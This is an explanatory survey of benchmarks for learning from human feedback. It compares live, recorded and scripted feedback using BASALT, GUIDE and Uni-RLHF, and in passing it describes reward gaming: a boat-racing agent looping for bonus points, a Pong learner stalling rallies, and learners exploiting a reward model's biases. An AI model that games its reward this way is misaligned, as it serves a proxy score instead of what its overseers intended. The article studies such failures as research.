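# Live, Recorded and Scripted Feedback in Benchmarks for Learning from Human Feedback

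## What these benchmarks measure and where the feedback comes from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods that train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of on a scoring rule that a programmer writes in advance. ChatGPT is the best-known product trained this way, and researchers also use RLHF on simulated robots and video games. A benchmark for these methods is a fixed set of tasks on which laboratories can compare results, and its designers have to decide where the feedback comes from. Live feedback comes from people who watch the system as it trains and respond to what it does. Recorded feedback comes from people who judge a batch of behaviour once, and every later experiment reuses their judgements. Scripted feedback comes from a program that computes the answers using a scoring rule hidden from the system.

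RLHF exists because good scoring rules are hard to write. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a learner receives a number called a reward after each action and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) to collect more reward. The function that produces the rewards has to capture everything the designer cares about, and often it doesn't. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that kept looping to pick up bonus points and never finished the race.

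### The training loop

In RLHF a teacher takes over the job of the reward function. The teacher is whoever or whatever supplies feedback during training, so a program can be one too. The usual cycle, as Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, set it out, goes like this:

1. The learner acts under its current policy, which may be random at the start, and the system stores what happened.
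2. A selection rule picks some of that behaviour to show the teacher, most often as pairs of short clips.
3. The teacher responds, for instance by choosing the better clip.
4. A training algorithm fits a reward model to the responses, so that the model predicts how good people would find a given piece of behaviour.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to earn more of this predicted reward. The new policy behaves differently, which yields new clips, and the cycle starts again.

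For a language model, the behaviour is a written answer to a prompt, and the teacher compares two answers. Some methods leave out the reward model and adjust the policy directly from the feedback. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), such methods were rare for a long time and have come back mainly in work on language models.

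The reward model saves human time, since a learner may need thousands of hours of practice and nobody can score all of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. These comparisons covered less than 1% of what the learner did. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. A typical pair took them three to five seconds, so a whole experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of their time. The learner kept practising against the latest version of the reward model while new answers came in.

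### Types of feedback and the Bradley-Terry model

Four forms of feedback appear in most benchmarks. A rating is a score for a single piece of behaviour, say from 1 to 10. A preference comparison is a judgement of which of two clips or answers is better. A correction is an improved version of something the learner did. A demonstration is an example of the task done well, which a person can usually give without having seen the learner.

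Preference comparisons dominate, partly because people find it easier to be consistent about which of two clips is better than about what number a clip deserves. But a comparison contains no number, and the policy needs one to maximise. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It treats each clip as having a total reward R, and assumes that the chance of a teacher preferring clip A to clip B depends only on the difference between the two totals:

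P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total of 3 and clip B a total of 2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the teacher picks A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Totals of 13 and 12 would give the same prediction because only the difference matters, as with Elo ratings in chess.

Training starts from the clip the teacher chose and adjusts the reward model's numbers to make that choice more probable. In the example, the adjustment is nearly three times as large if the teacher picks B than if the teacher picks A, because the model already gave A the higher probability. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to about 71%. This correction matters more for lopsided pairs, because people sometimes press the wrong button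 even when one clip is plainly better, and the uncorrected formula treats such mistakes as almost impossible.

### Teachers and judges

People can take part in a benchmark as teachers, whose responses during training change the learner, or as judges, who score the finished system without changing it. The two roles are easy to confuse because both can involve the same task, such as watching two clips and picking the better one.

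Many benchmarks use people either to teach the agent or to judge it, but not both. On their standard tasks, Christiano and colleagues used contractors as teachers, then measured the result with the task's own reward function, which the agent had never seen. BASALT, the Minecraft contest that Shah and colleagues proposed, has tasks with no reward function, such as building a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it. Human judges watch videos of two competing agents and say which did the task better, and a rating system turns their verdicts into a ranking.

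A program can also both give the feedback and judge the results. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained language models on choices made by a large reward model, which had learned from real human feedback. The same reward model then judged the trained systems on 1,000 new prompts. This is convenient, but if the reward model favors some responses that people wouldn't, a learner that picks up the same bias gets a better score for it.

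What the score measures also depends on the task. Most benchmarks report how well the trained policy performs after a given amount of feedback. This measures learning from feedback only if the learner could not have done as well without it, and often it could. Shah and colleagues point to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where a learner with a constant, uninformative reward still reached about a third of expert performance. The episode ended when the robot fell, so staying upright longer earned a higher score. Christiano and colleagues removed such early endings from their tasks for this reason. The problem is just as common in collections of stored behaviour. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin (2023) found that a trivial reward function already produced a good policy in many existing collections.

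### Live feedback, recorded feedback and scripted oracles

Two questions are enough to place any source of feedback: whose behaviour does the teacher rate, and who supplies the answer?

The behaviour that receives feedback is current if this learner produced it in this training run, recently enough for the feedback to affect the rest of the run. It is stored if it comes from somewhere else, such as an earlier system or a human player. The feedback can come from a person, a record of what people said earlier, or a program.

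Live feedback is a person's response, during training, to the learner's current behaviour. Recorded feedback consists of human judgements of stored behaviour, collected once and reused in later experiments. A scripted oracle is a program that computes its answers from the benchmark's reward function, which is hidden from the learner. B-Pref, a benchmark for learning from preference comparisons, uses scripted oracles. They are one kind of simulated teacher, a term that covers any machine stand-in for a human teacher, including models fitted to human feedback and language models prompted to give opinions.

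| Whose behaviour | A person answers | A record answers | A program answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner's current behaviour | Live feedback | No entry: nobody has judged this behaviour yet | Scripted oracle or other simulated teacher, responding during training |
| Stored behaviour | The one-off collection of a dataset | Recorded feedback | Machine-made labels on a fixed dataset |

The main weakness of recorded feedback is that it lacks judgements of some behaviour, as the "no entry" cell indicates. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) is a typical example. For its simulated robot tasks, it reused human labels that other researchers had published in 2023, covering 100 or 500 pairs of 100-step trajectories per dataset. If a new learner moves in a way unlike any of those trajectories, the dataset has no judgement of that movement.

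Researchers more often speak of "online" and "offline" RLHF, which covers only part of the distinction. In *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), offline means that the learner has only preferences collected beforehand, and online means that it can gather more as it learns. Neither term specifies whether a person gives the feedback. Asghari and colleagues, for example, compared offline and online methods but used no human answers in either condition. In the offline method, every pair of responses came from the initial model. The online methods updated the model after each batch of 64 prompts and drew the next pairs from the updated version. The best online method, which also selected the most uncertain pairs, performed as well with fewer than 20,000 choices as the offline method did with 200,000.

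### Hard cases

Feedback is live when a person responds to the current learner's own behaviour and the response arrives in time to affect its training. Ratings of the learner's clips can therefore count as live even if they are given an hour later. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a narrower kind, real-time feedback, in which the trainer watches the learner act and responds to each decision at once. Delay has drawbacks, since the policy may have changed by the time the rating arrives. When one of the contractors working for Christiano and colleagues strayed from the usual schedule, the learner's progress on Hopper became irregular. Feedback that arrives after the run has ended can no longer help that learner, but it remains as a record for the next one.

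When a program labels stored clips, the feedback comes from a scripted oracle, even though it reaches the researcher as a file of clips and answers, just as recorded human feedback does. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) builds datasets like this from clips of expert systems saved at different stages of their training, with labels computed from the task's true reward. These labels are perfectly consistent, but they cover only what the stored clips contain. Whether labels come from a program or from people can change results. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one of the competing methods did much worse with labels from a program than with labels from people.

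A reward model fitted to old human labels and then applied to new behaviour is harder to place. The teacher that Asghari and colleagues used was of this kind. It is a program, it responds to current behaviour, and from the learner's side it is indistinguishable from a scripted oracle. But a scripted oracle's reward function defines the task, so within the benchmark its answers are right by construction. The fitted model only estimates what people would say, and the estimate gets shakier as the learner moves away from the behaviour that people originally judged. It therefore counts as a simulated teacher but not as a scripted oracle. (Ordinary RLHF has a fitted reward model too, in step 4 of the loop. That one is part of the learner's own training and not a source of feedback.)

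Lastly, a benchmark can supply a fixed dataset for training and use live judges at the end. BASALT provides human demonstrations for training and has people judge videos of the resulting agents, though entrants may ignore the demonstrations and collect other feedback themselves. Shah and colleagues count demonstrations as feedback in a broad sense. An entrant who trains only on the supplied dataset is learning from recorded feedback, even though the judging is live. Human judges make the score more believable for a task that nobody can formalise, but their judgments come too late for the learner to correct its mistakes.

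### Four criteria

Ecological validity is how far a benchmark result holds in real use. Real teachers get tired and distracted, misunderstand the task, answer late and disagree with one another, and Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues argue that synthetic feedback can miss all of this. People may also care about things that the task's reward function ignores. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that participants often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar rewards. The method it tested still did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones, so unrealistic feedback does not always make a result misleading.

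A fair comparison takes more than one run, so its full cost includes the money, human hours and computing time for every run. Christiano and colleagues put 5,000 labels for an Atari game at about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. But they did each human-feedback experiment only once, while they averaged their synthetic-feedback results over three or five runs. For language models, Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the cost of getting the most out of human data at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

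Reproducibility is whether another laboratory that repeats the experiment gets the same result. Shah and colleagues call an evaluation replicable if repeating it gives exactly the same scores, and reproducible if the scores are similar and consistent. A program can meet the first standard if the laboratory fixes the seed, the number that determines an experiment's random choices, but human judges can meet only the second.

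The remaining criterion, response to new behaviour, is whether the source of feedback can give a sensible answer when the learner does something nobody anticipated. Christiano and colleagues tested what happens without it by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced a learner that avoided losing points but never tried to score, and the rallies went on endlessly. The comparisons came from a scripted oracle with access to the true reward, so the failure arose because the oracle was never given those rallies to rate, not because its answers were wrong.

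## Benchmarks with live human teachers

A person watching the learner play Pong could have marked down the endless rallies as soon as they appeared. A stored dataset can't do that, but a benchmark built on live feedback needs people every time somebody trains a learner. The BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) competitions, which ran in Minecraft in 2021 and 2022, allowed teams to train their agents on live feedback. The organisers would hire contractors to give the feedback again when they checked the winning entries, but hardly any team used live feedback.

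### Why BASALT has no reward function

Researchers usually test feedback methods on an existing game or robot simulation and score the learner with a reward function hidden from it. Shah and colleagues point out that the game itself can reveal the goal. In many Atari games, a player that makes the wrong moves gets stuck or dies. Agents driven only by curiosity, with no reward signal, therefore tend to get high scores, because they must stay alive to see anything new. Hopper has the same flaw, since staying upright is enough to get a decent score.

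Rohin Shah, the lead organiser, gave a further reason in his *Alignment Newsletter*. Researchers who have the true reward function can use it to tune their algorithm's settings. Someone with a real task and no reward function can't do this, so published results may be too optimistic.

The organisers responded by choosing tasks that they thought no program could score, because a team could use any automatic score as a reward function and train on it without human feedback. They also considered tasks that a program could score from internal game data that teams could not access under the rules, but found none they liked as much. Minecraft suited them because players pursue so many different goals that an agent can't infer from its surroundings alone which one it should pursue. It is also popular enough that skilled players are easy to hire.

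### The four tasks

Each task consists of a short description in English and a starting situation. With the time limits of 2022, the tasks were:

- **FindCave** (three minutes): starting on a plain, find a cave and end the episode inside it. Digging down from the surface is against the rules.
- **MakeWaterfall** (five minutes): starting in the mountains with a bucket of water, make a beautiful waterfall, then move to a good spot and take a scenic picture of it.
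- **CreateVillageAnimalPen** (five minutes): next to a village house, build a pen with a gate and get at least two animals of the same kind into it, without harming the village.
- **BuildVillageHouse** (twelve minutes): build a new house in the style of the village and in a suitable place, again without doing harm, then give a brief tour.

Some parts of these descriptions are easy to check and others are hard. A program with access to the game's data could count the sheep in a pen, but it would struggle to judge whether a waterfall is beautiful or a house matches its neighbours. The agents could use only the screen image and their inventory. Teams could not extract other information from the simulator, because a robot in the real world has no such source.

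For 2021 the organisers supplied 40 to 80 recordings of people attempting each task, along with a baseline agent that imitated them. On MakeWaterfall, the agent learned to walk up to existing waterfalls but seldom made one, probably because pouring out the bucket takes up a tiny fraction of any recording. AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest, suggested that people could help by watching the agent's attempts and pointing out when it should have poured the water.

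### The rules for live feedback

An entry consisted of four trained agents, one per task, and the code that had trained them. Any code that collected human feedback had to do so in English, through typed commands or a graphical interface that a person could use after at most 30 minutes of instruction. After the judging, the organisers reran the top entries' training code with up to four days of computing and ten hours of feedback from hired contractors. Teams could divide both budgets among the four tasks as they wished. Shah and colleagues had originally proposed roughly five hours of feedback per task, twice as much in total.

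This retraining was a check for cheating. Prizes depended on the agents that teams submitted, and the retrained versions only had to behave similarly. So the contest never scored how well a method worked with teachers its inventors had not chosen, which another laboratory would want to know before adopting the method.

Conditions were also poor for real-time feedback. AIcrowd warned teams that their code might wait a few hours for a contractor, and that contractors might find it hard to play Minecraft well over a remote connection. The code could request help in batches, such as ten minutes every hour, which is enough for rating clips but not for reacting to an agent as it moves.

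### Paired videos and TrueSkill

The judges compared videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same new Minecraft world, and could call a draw. Shah and colleagues expected judging to cost about $100 per submission, so they planned to pay for it only at the end. A reasonably stable ranking took thousands of comparisons in 2021, as Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*.

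The rating system, TrueSkill, infers skill from wins and losses as Elo ratings do, but it also estimates the error in each rating. It describes an agent's skill by a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In any one match, the agent's performance is its skill plus some random noise, with standard deviation β. Agent A wins if its performance exceeds B's by more than a fixed margin ε, and a smaller gap in either direction is a draw. The chance that A wins is therefore:

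P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B − ε) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, so 0 gives 50% and 1 gives about 84%. After each verdict, the winner's mean goes up and the loser's goes down. The change is larger if the result was surprising or the ratings were still uncertain. A draw pulls the two means towards each other.

The organisers then combined the four tasks into a single score. For each task, they subtracted the average rating of all entries and divided by the standard deviation between entries, or by 1 if the standard deviation was smaller than 1. This minimum matters when all the agents are about equally bad. On the house task in 2021, scores ran only from −0.12 to 0.18. Dividing by the actual standard deviation would have turned that 0.18 into roughly 2, so a meaningless difference could have decided the contest.

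A TrueSkill score is meaningful only within the group of agents that produced it. Averages of 0.67 in 2021 and 0.73 in 2022 do not show that agents improved, because the opponents were different.

### The 2021 results

About 300 people registered for the first contest, and ten teams entered agents for all four tasks. None of the top teams used live feedback.

*Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes the entry from the winning team, KAIROS. The team labelled 81,888 images by hand to train a program to recognise caves, animals, open ground and other useful sights. These labels are recorded feedback because the images came from recordings of human players, not from the agent's own attempts. A second, hand-written program used the results to decide what the agent should do next. The agent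 learned to navigate by imitation, and scripts handled harder steps such as building.

The team had first looked for ways to learn each task as a whole. Imitation gave poor results with so few recordings, a more elaborate form of imitation needed too much computing power, and ordinary reinforcement learning needed a reward, which the tasks did not provide. The runner-up, obsidian, used only the recordings. Its algorithm, IQ-Learn, infers from them how valuable each action is.

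The third-place team, NotYourRL, came closest to the RLHF training loop. The team planned to fit a reward model to people's comparisons of clips, but ran short of time and wrote a program to make the choices instead. The program always ranked clips of human players above clips of the agent, and clips of the agent above clips of random play. It also ranked later parts of an episode above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these choices with over 80% accuracy, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted an agent trained by imitation alone.

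NotYourRL thought that real human feedback would have worked better. That is plausible, since the program ranked clips by their source, regardless of what happened in them. A clip of a person walking across a field would be ranked above one of an agent that had just poured its bucket in the perfect place. The program could respond immediately to new behavior, but its responses contained almost no information about the task.

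KAIROS finished with an average score of 0.67, obsidian with 0.61 and NotYourRL with 0.55. The next team scored 0.05, and the imitation baseline scored −0.21. In their retrospective, Shah and colleagues estimate that the typical uncertainty of one agent's rating on one task is about 0.7. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, an agent's average score has an uncertainty of roughly a third of a point, almost three times the gap between first and third place. The organisers agree that another round of judging might have reordered the top three. KAIROS also led because of its score of 2.81 on the waterfall task, as it scored close to zero on the other three tasks.

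During the contest, teams had even less information. Visitors and rival teams could compare videos on a public leaderboard, with a lottery to encourage them, but they made too few comparisons, and the final ranking was completely different from the leaderboard's. A team that changed its algorithm in September had no dependable way to find out whether the change had helped.

### The 2022 results

For the second contest, the organisers supplied over 600 hours of demonstrations and VPT, a set of models that OpenAI had pretrained on videos of Minecraft play. Agents could now start out able to walk and explore. Prizes for interesting research were meant to reward teams that learned from human feedback even if they didn't win. AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* also announced $100,000 for human-level performance on three of the four tasks, which meant that judges had to prefer the agent to human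 players at least half the time. The organisers later made a public dataset from the contest.

KAIROS, with several of the same members as in 2021, this time trained its agent on live comparisons of its latest attempts, as the organisers had hoped. The agent learned from these comparisons through a reward model while also imitating the demonstrations. The team won a research prize for this approach, but its agent scored slightly below the organisers' imitation baseline on the leaderboard. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports the scores below.

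| Entry | Method | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoUp (1st) | Scripts, image recognition and learned navigation | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | Copying actions from similar recorded situations | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline | Imitation | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation and live comparisons | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
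| Higher-scoring of two human players | | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |

GoUp won with much the same method that KAIROS had used the year before. The team labelled about 26,000 images taken mostly or wholly from recordings, trained programs to find caves, animals and flat ground, and wrote scripts for the rest. Its agent built a house using fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors. The organisers had hoped that four varied tasks would encourage general methods, but scripting each task separately worked well in both years. Even so, no agent came close to the human players on any task.

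Judging moved from a small pool of contractors to Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers had to pass a test of basic Minecraft knowledge and give a reason for every verdict. The organisers removed 417 poor answers, leaving 3,049 from 65 people. Judges called a draw in 28% to 44% of comparisons, depending on the task, compared with 80% in 2021. Milani and colleagues caution that the change of rater pool may account for the drop. Better agents or the need to justify each choice could also explain it. The pen and house tasks had the highest draw rates, so the organisers paid for extra answers on both to get a stable ranking.

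### Why live feedback went unused

The rules and the teams' own accounts suggest several reasons. One is that ten hours of feedback for four tasks is not much, at two and a half hours per task. In that time, the contractors working for Christiano and colleagues could have compared 1,800 to 3,000 pairs of clips, but their clips lasted only one or two seconds. Watching two full attempts at the waterfall task can take ten minutes, and at that pace two and a half hours is enough for 15 comparisons. Shorter clips would allow more comparisons, but a two-second clip rarely shows whether a house suits its village.

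The ten hours also covered only one training run. The organisers' contractors gave feedback only at the end, to repeat a run the team had already completed, so the team had to provide any feedback during development itself or find other people to do it. Trying five versions of an algorithm with ten hours of feedback each would have taken 50 hours. Writing a script also took time, but the team could then rerun it without more human work.

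Weak agents were probably another obstacle, because comparisons cannot reward an agent for something it never does, such as pouring its bucket. AIcrowd advised teams to use comparisons only after training on demonstrations, so that the agent would do something more sensible than spin around. In 2021 most agents never got far enough for comparisons to help. Paid judges saw no winner in 80% of comparisons between different teams' finished agents, and a teacher comparing two clips of the same unfinished agent would have seen even less difference.

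The main ranking gave no advantage to teams that used live feedback. The 2022 rules in AIcrowd's *MineRL BASALT Competition* explicitly allowed hard-coded movement, and the judges saw only the finished agent. The organisers intended this, because engineers in the real world are free to write scripts. In 2021 they also gave teams a baseline for imitation but none for learning from comparisons, so teams that wanted live feedback had to build the whole system from scratch.

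BASALT tested how well a team could satisfy human judges by any permitted means, not whether live feedback helps. KAIROS's low score in 2022 is weak evidence against live feedback, because the agent differed from the baseline in both its imitation algorithm and its use of feedback, and their scores were only 0.04 apart. To isolate the effect of live feedback, researchers would have to train the same agent several times with live comparisons and several times without, then have judges compare the results.

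### Minecraft agents in 2026

The BASALT tasks are still in use, but recent work on them has dropped live teachers and paired judging. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen et al., 2026) introduces an agent called Mirror. One part generates a short video of what a good player would do next, and another predicts the keystrokes and mouse movements that would produce it. The first part learned from recordings of people, including the BASALT demonstrations. The second learned from five hours of the agent's own play, without rewards or human feedback. Adding recordings that include the players' keystrokes improved the results slightly.

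| Task | GoUp, scripted | UniTeam | Mirror | Mirror with recorded keystrokes | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 36% | 64% | 82% | 91% | 95% |
| MakeWaterfall | 36% | 0% | 36% | 45% | 100% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 91% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

All the agents' percentages are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests about eleven attempts per task. If so, Mirror found only two more caves than UniTeam. The zeros for the pen and the house are clearer, since none of the nine other learned agents in the comparison completed either task.

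These success rates are based on objective criteria and can differ a good deal from judges' opinions. GoUp's scripts built an acceptable house 91% of the time, close to the human rate, but the 2022 judges gave GoUp 1.11 for its houses and the two human players about 2.3. BASALT's aim was for agents to build houses that people like as much as a human player's, which is evidently harder than meeting the criteria.

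The comparison also leaves out the strongest general-purpose models, so it doesn't show that current AI can't build a pen. Those models do well on other Minecraft tasks. In *Mine Odyssey*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked them to visit landmarks in a given order in copies of real places, from Midtown Manhattan to Buckingham Palace. GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the 180 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9%. A program checked each arrival from the player's coordinates, so the benchmark needed no teachers or judges.

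*MineExplorer* (2026) tested such automatic scoring against human opinion. People watched Claude Opus 4.6 attempt tasks and rated it on a five-point scale. Their ratings averaged nearly 4 when it passed every automatic milestone and less than 3 when it passed none. This result supports using milestones for tasks with clear stages. It gives less support for using them on a task like the waterfall, where an agent can complete every stage and still take an ugly picture.

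### GUIDE and feedback in real time

In *GUIDE* (2024), Zhang, Ji and colleagues had people rate an agent while it was playing, whereas BASALT's contractors could at best have rated clips some time after the agent produced them. In earlier live-feedback systems, trainers usually pressed a button for good or bad. GUIDE shows a panel next to the game, and the trainer moves the mouse over it to give a rating anywhere on a continuous scale. Every step the agent takes receives a rating, and the trainer never has to stop and click.

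People need a moment to react, so a rating really belongs to something the agent did earlier. GUIDE shifts all ratings back by a fixed amount, two seconds in a bowling game and one second in two maze games. The researchers chose these values by trying the system on themselves. The shifted rating f_t is then added to whatever reward the game gives at that step:

r_t = f_t + r_t(game)

In one of the maze games, the agent earns 10 points for finding a treasure and loses 1 point for each step. Until the agent first finds the treasure, every move gets the same reward, good or bad. The trainer's feedback helps the agent tell good moves from bad ones before then. For example, the trainer can approve when the agent enters a part of the maze it hasn't seen.

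Fifty adults with no knowledge of the games or the algorithm took part, and each received $20 per session. Most earlier studies of real-time feedback had fewer than ten participants, often including the system's designers. Each person trained an agent for ten minutes per game, for a total of just over eight hours of live feedback on each game. The researchers regularly tested the agents in situations that were not part of their training.

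In the bowling game, all the methods did about equally well. In the mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same learning algorithm without human feedback, and it reached that algorithm's level in half the training time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, it also beat an improved version of Deep TAMER, an older real-time method, by up to 40 percentage points.

GUIDE compared its agent with one that had no human help, which BASALT did not do. The treasure game has its own reward, so an agent can learn something from that alone. The BASALT organisers' objection to Atari would therefore apply to GUIDE's success rate without this comparison. But the agent without a trainer had the same reward and training time, so the difference between the two measures what the feedback added. Zhang and colleagues also trained agents on a detailed reward they had designed by hand, to estimate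 the best that feedback could achieve.

The result depends on who does the training. Before the experiment, participants took six cognitive tests, including tests of reaction time and mental rotation of shapes. The 15 people with the highest scores on these tests trained better agents than the group as a whole. In a hide-and-seek game, people with faster reactions did better, perhaps because a fixed shift of one second matches their ratings to the right moments. A laboratory that recruited engineering students might therefore report a higher score for GUIDE than one that recruited from the general public, even with identical code.

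A human trainer rates the agent live for ten minutes while a neural network learns to predict the ratings from the situation and the agent's action. The network then replaces the trainer as a simulated teacher for another ten minutes. This saves human time, but it assumes that the trainer has a fixed rule for rating each action and that ten minutes are enough to learn it. The main evidence for the network is an inspection of its ratings on new stretches of play. A stronger test would compare it with trainers who stayed for the full twenty minutes, since the agent may do things in the second half that the trainer never rated.

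*Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a follow-up, drops the assumption that a given rating always means the same thing. It compares ratings only within a short time window and converts them into pairwise preferences, so learning suffers less when a trainer becomes stricter over ten minutes.

There still seems to be no benchmark from 2025 or 2026 that requires live human teachers, and some researchers are trying to remove them from training. In robotics, a person often watches the robot and takes over when it is about to make a mistake. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long such training can last, and propose a system that corrects the robot without a person. RealtimeBench, from *The World Won't Wait* (2026), tests agents in six types of game that keep running while the agent decides what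 to do. The accompanying training method uses a large language model as the teacher. This model practises the games offline and writes guidance for a faster model to use during play.

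## Recorded feedback and behaviour missing from the record

Laboratories that reuse recorded feedback don't have to hire contractors or wait for them to log in, but the learner gets no feedback on behaviour that the stored clips don't show.

### How Uni-RLHF works

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, published human feedback on 30 tasks, including simulated robots, Atari games and driving. Nearly all of it consists of preference comparisons, and an experiment with them has five steps:

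1. The experimenter takes a fixed collection of trajectories. Most come from D4RL, a public library of stored robot behaviour. For each driving task, the researchers recorded 800 drives by a mediocre agent and 200 by an expert one.
2. The labels come with the collection. For each task, people compared 2,000 pairs of clips lasting two to four seconds, and could call a tie.
3. A reward model learns to predict these choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
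4. The reward model assigns a reward to every step of every stored trajectory, and an offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the result. The learner never acts during this training. It has to work out from other agents' recorded steps which actions lead to high reward.
5. The finished policy acts in the simulator, and the task's original reward function scores it.

For the robot tasks, the benchmark converts the result to a scale on which 0 is random play and 100 is an expert:

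normalised score = 100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score)

The policy may behave in new ways in the last step, but no person sees that behaviour. Yuan and colleagues list this as a limitation because a real application may have no predefined reward to score with.

The labels came from about 100 paid workers aged 18 to 45, none of whom had done research in robotics or reinforcement learning. They followed written rules. For Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the rule was to prefer the clip in which the robot got farther to the right, unless that robot slipped or was about to fall and the other walked normally. Workers also saw five examples with the researchers' explanations, and those who labelled Atari clips first had to play the game for at least ten minutes. The researchers mixed in some clips they had labelled themselves and threw out labels that fell below an accuracy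 threshold.

To test this procedure, the researchers labelled 300 clips of a left turn at a junction and compared the workers' answers with their own. Agreement rose when workers saw the examples and rose again with the filter, to 98%. That figure measures how well the workers applied the researchers' rules, but it is weak evidence of what they would have preferred without them. Strict rules make the labels cleaner but remove some of the disagreement that real teachers would show.

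### Results on the crowd's labels

The main results compare three sources of reward: the task's true reward function, a reward model fitted to a scripted oracle's labels, and one fitted to the crowd's labels. The averages below are for IQL, the most stable of the three offline algorithms tested, with a simple neural network as the reward model.

| Tasks | True reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
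|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robots (9 datasets) | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (6 datasets) | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand (9 datasets) | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |

IQL scores between one and ten points lower when the crowd's labels replace the true reward. Other algorithms lose much more. CQL, also widely used, drops from 78.3 to 50.1 on the walking and running robots.

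Results from a single dataset can be misleading. On one Hopper dataset, IQL scored 87 with the simple reward model and 23 with a transformer based on the earlier Preference Transformer. With the same clips and labels, CQL scored 2 with the simple model and 53 with the transformer. Which reward model looked clearly better on this dataset therefore depended on the algorithm used to test it.

The driving tasks are better evidence for the value of human labels, because a good reward function for driving is hard to write. The researchers' reward function combined penalties for collisions and lane changes with rewards for progress, and took several rounds of adjustment. A policy trained on it completed the left turn 53% of the time, compared with 70% for a policy trained on the crowd's comparisons. On the two straight-road tasks, the hand-written reward did better by 9 and 5 percentage points,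 so the averages are almost equal.

### What a fixed set of labels can rank

Every experimenter has the same clips and answers, so Uni-RLHF is well suited to comparing reward models, offline algorithms and ways of handling wrong labels. But the comparison is informative only if the reward affects the score, and sometimes it has little effect.

Shin replaced every reward in a dataset with the same constant and trained the policy as usual. On a medium-quality Hopper dataset, the score rose from 1,152 with the true reward to 1,193 with the constant one. On the equivalent dataset for HalfCheetah, a running robot, the score fell only from 4,096 to 3,984. Uni-RLHF uses datasets of both kinds. On a maze dataset recorded as a robot travelled to random places, the constant reward cut the score from 135 to 31.

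The algorithm in this test, advantage-weighted regression, shows why. It imitates the stored actions, but gives each one a weight:

weight = exp((R − V) / β)

R is the reward that followed the action, V is the reward the learner would expect from that situation, and β is a setting. If all rewards are zero, R and V are both zero and every weight is 1. The learner then copies all the stored behaviour equally, which works well if that behaviour was good. In the maze, copying means wandering to random places.

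Uni-RLHF uses other algorithms, and the drop in CQL's scores shows that a poor reward can still hurt performance there. Even so, readers can't tell from a score of 73 how much the labels contributed. A constant-reward result beside each score would help. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar comparison for simulated robot arms. On a pushing task, a reward of zero everywhere scored 57.5 and the paper's preference-learning method scored 59.1, so that task is almost no test of learning from preferences. On a sweeping task, the scores were 29.0 and 78.5.

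The fixed labels also take away the learner's choice of what to ask next. A method may work out which pair of clips would be most informative, but it can't get an answer unless somebody happened to label that pair. Yuan and colleagues had to collect new labels to compare selection rules. With 100 comparisons on a Hopper dataset, randomly chosen pairs led to a score of 43. Pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed led to a score of 63. (They report a similar gain in a maze, but two of the three maze figures match results from other experiments in the paper to the second decimal, one of them for a different algorithm, so they may be a copying error.)

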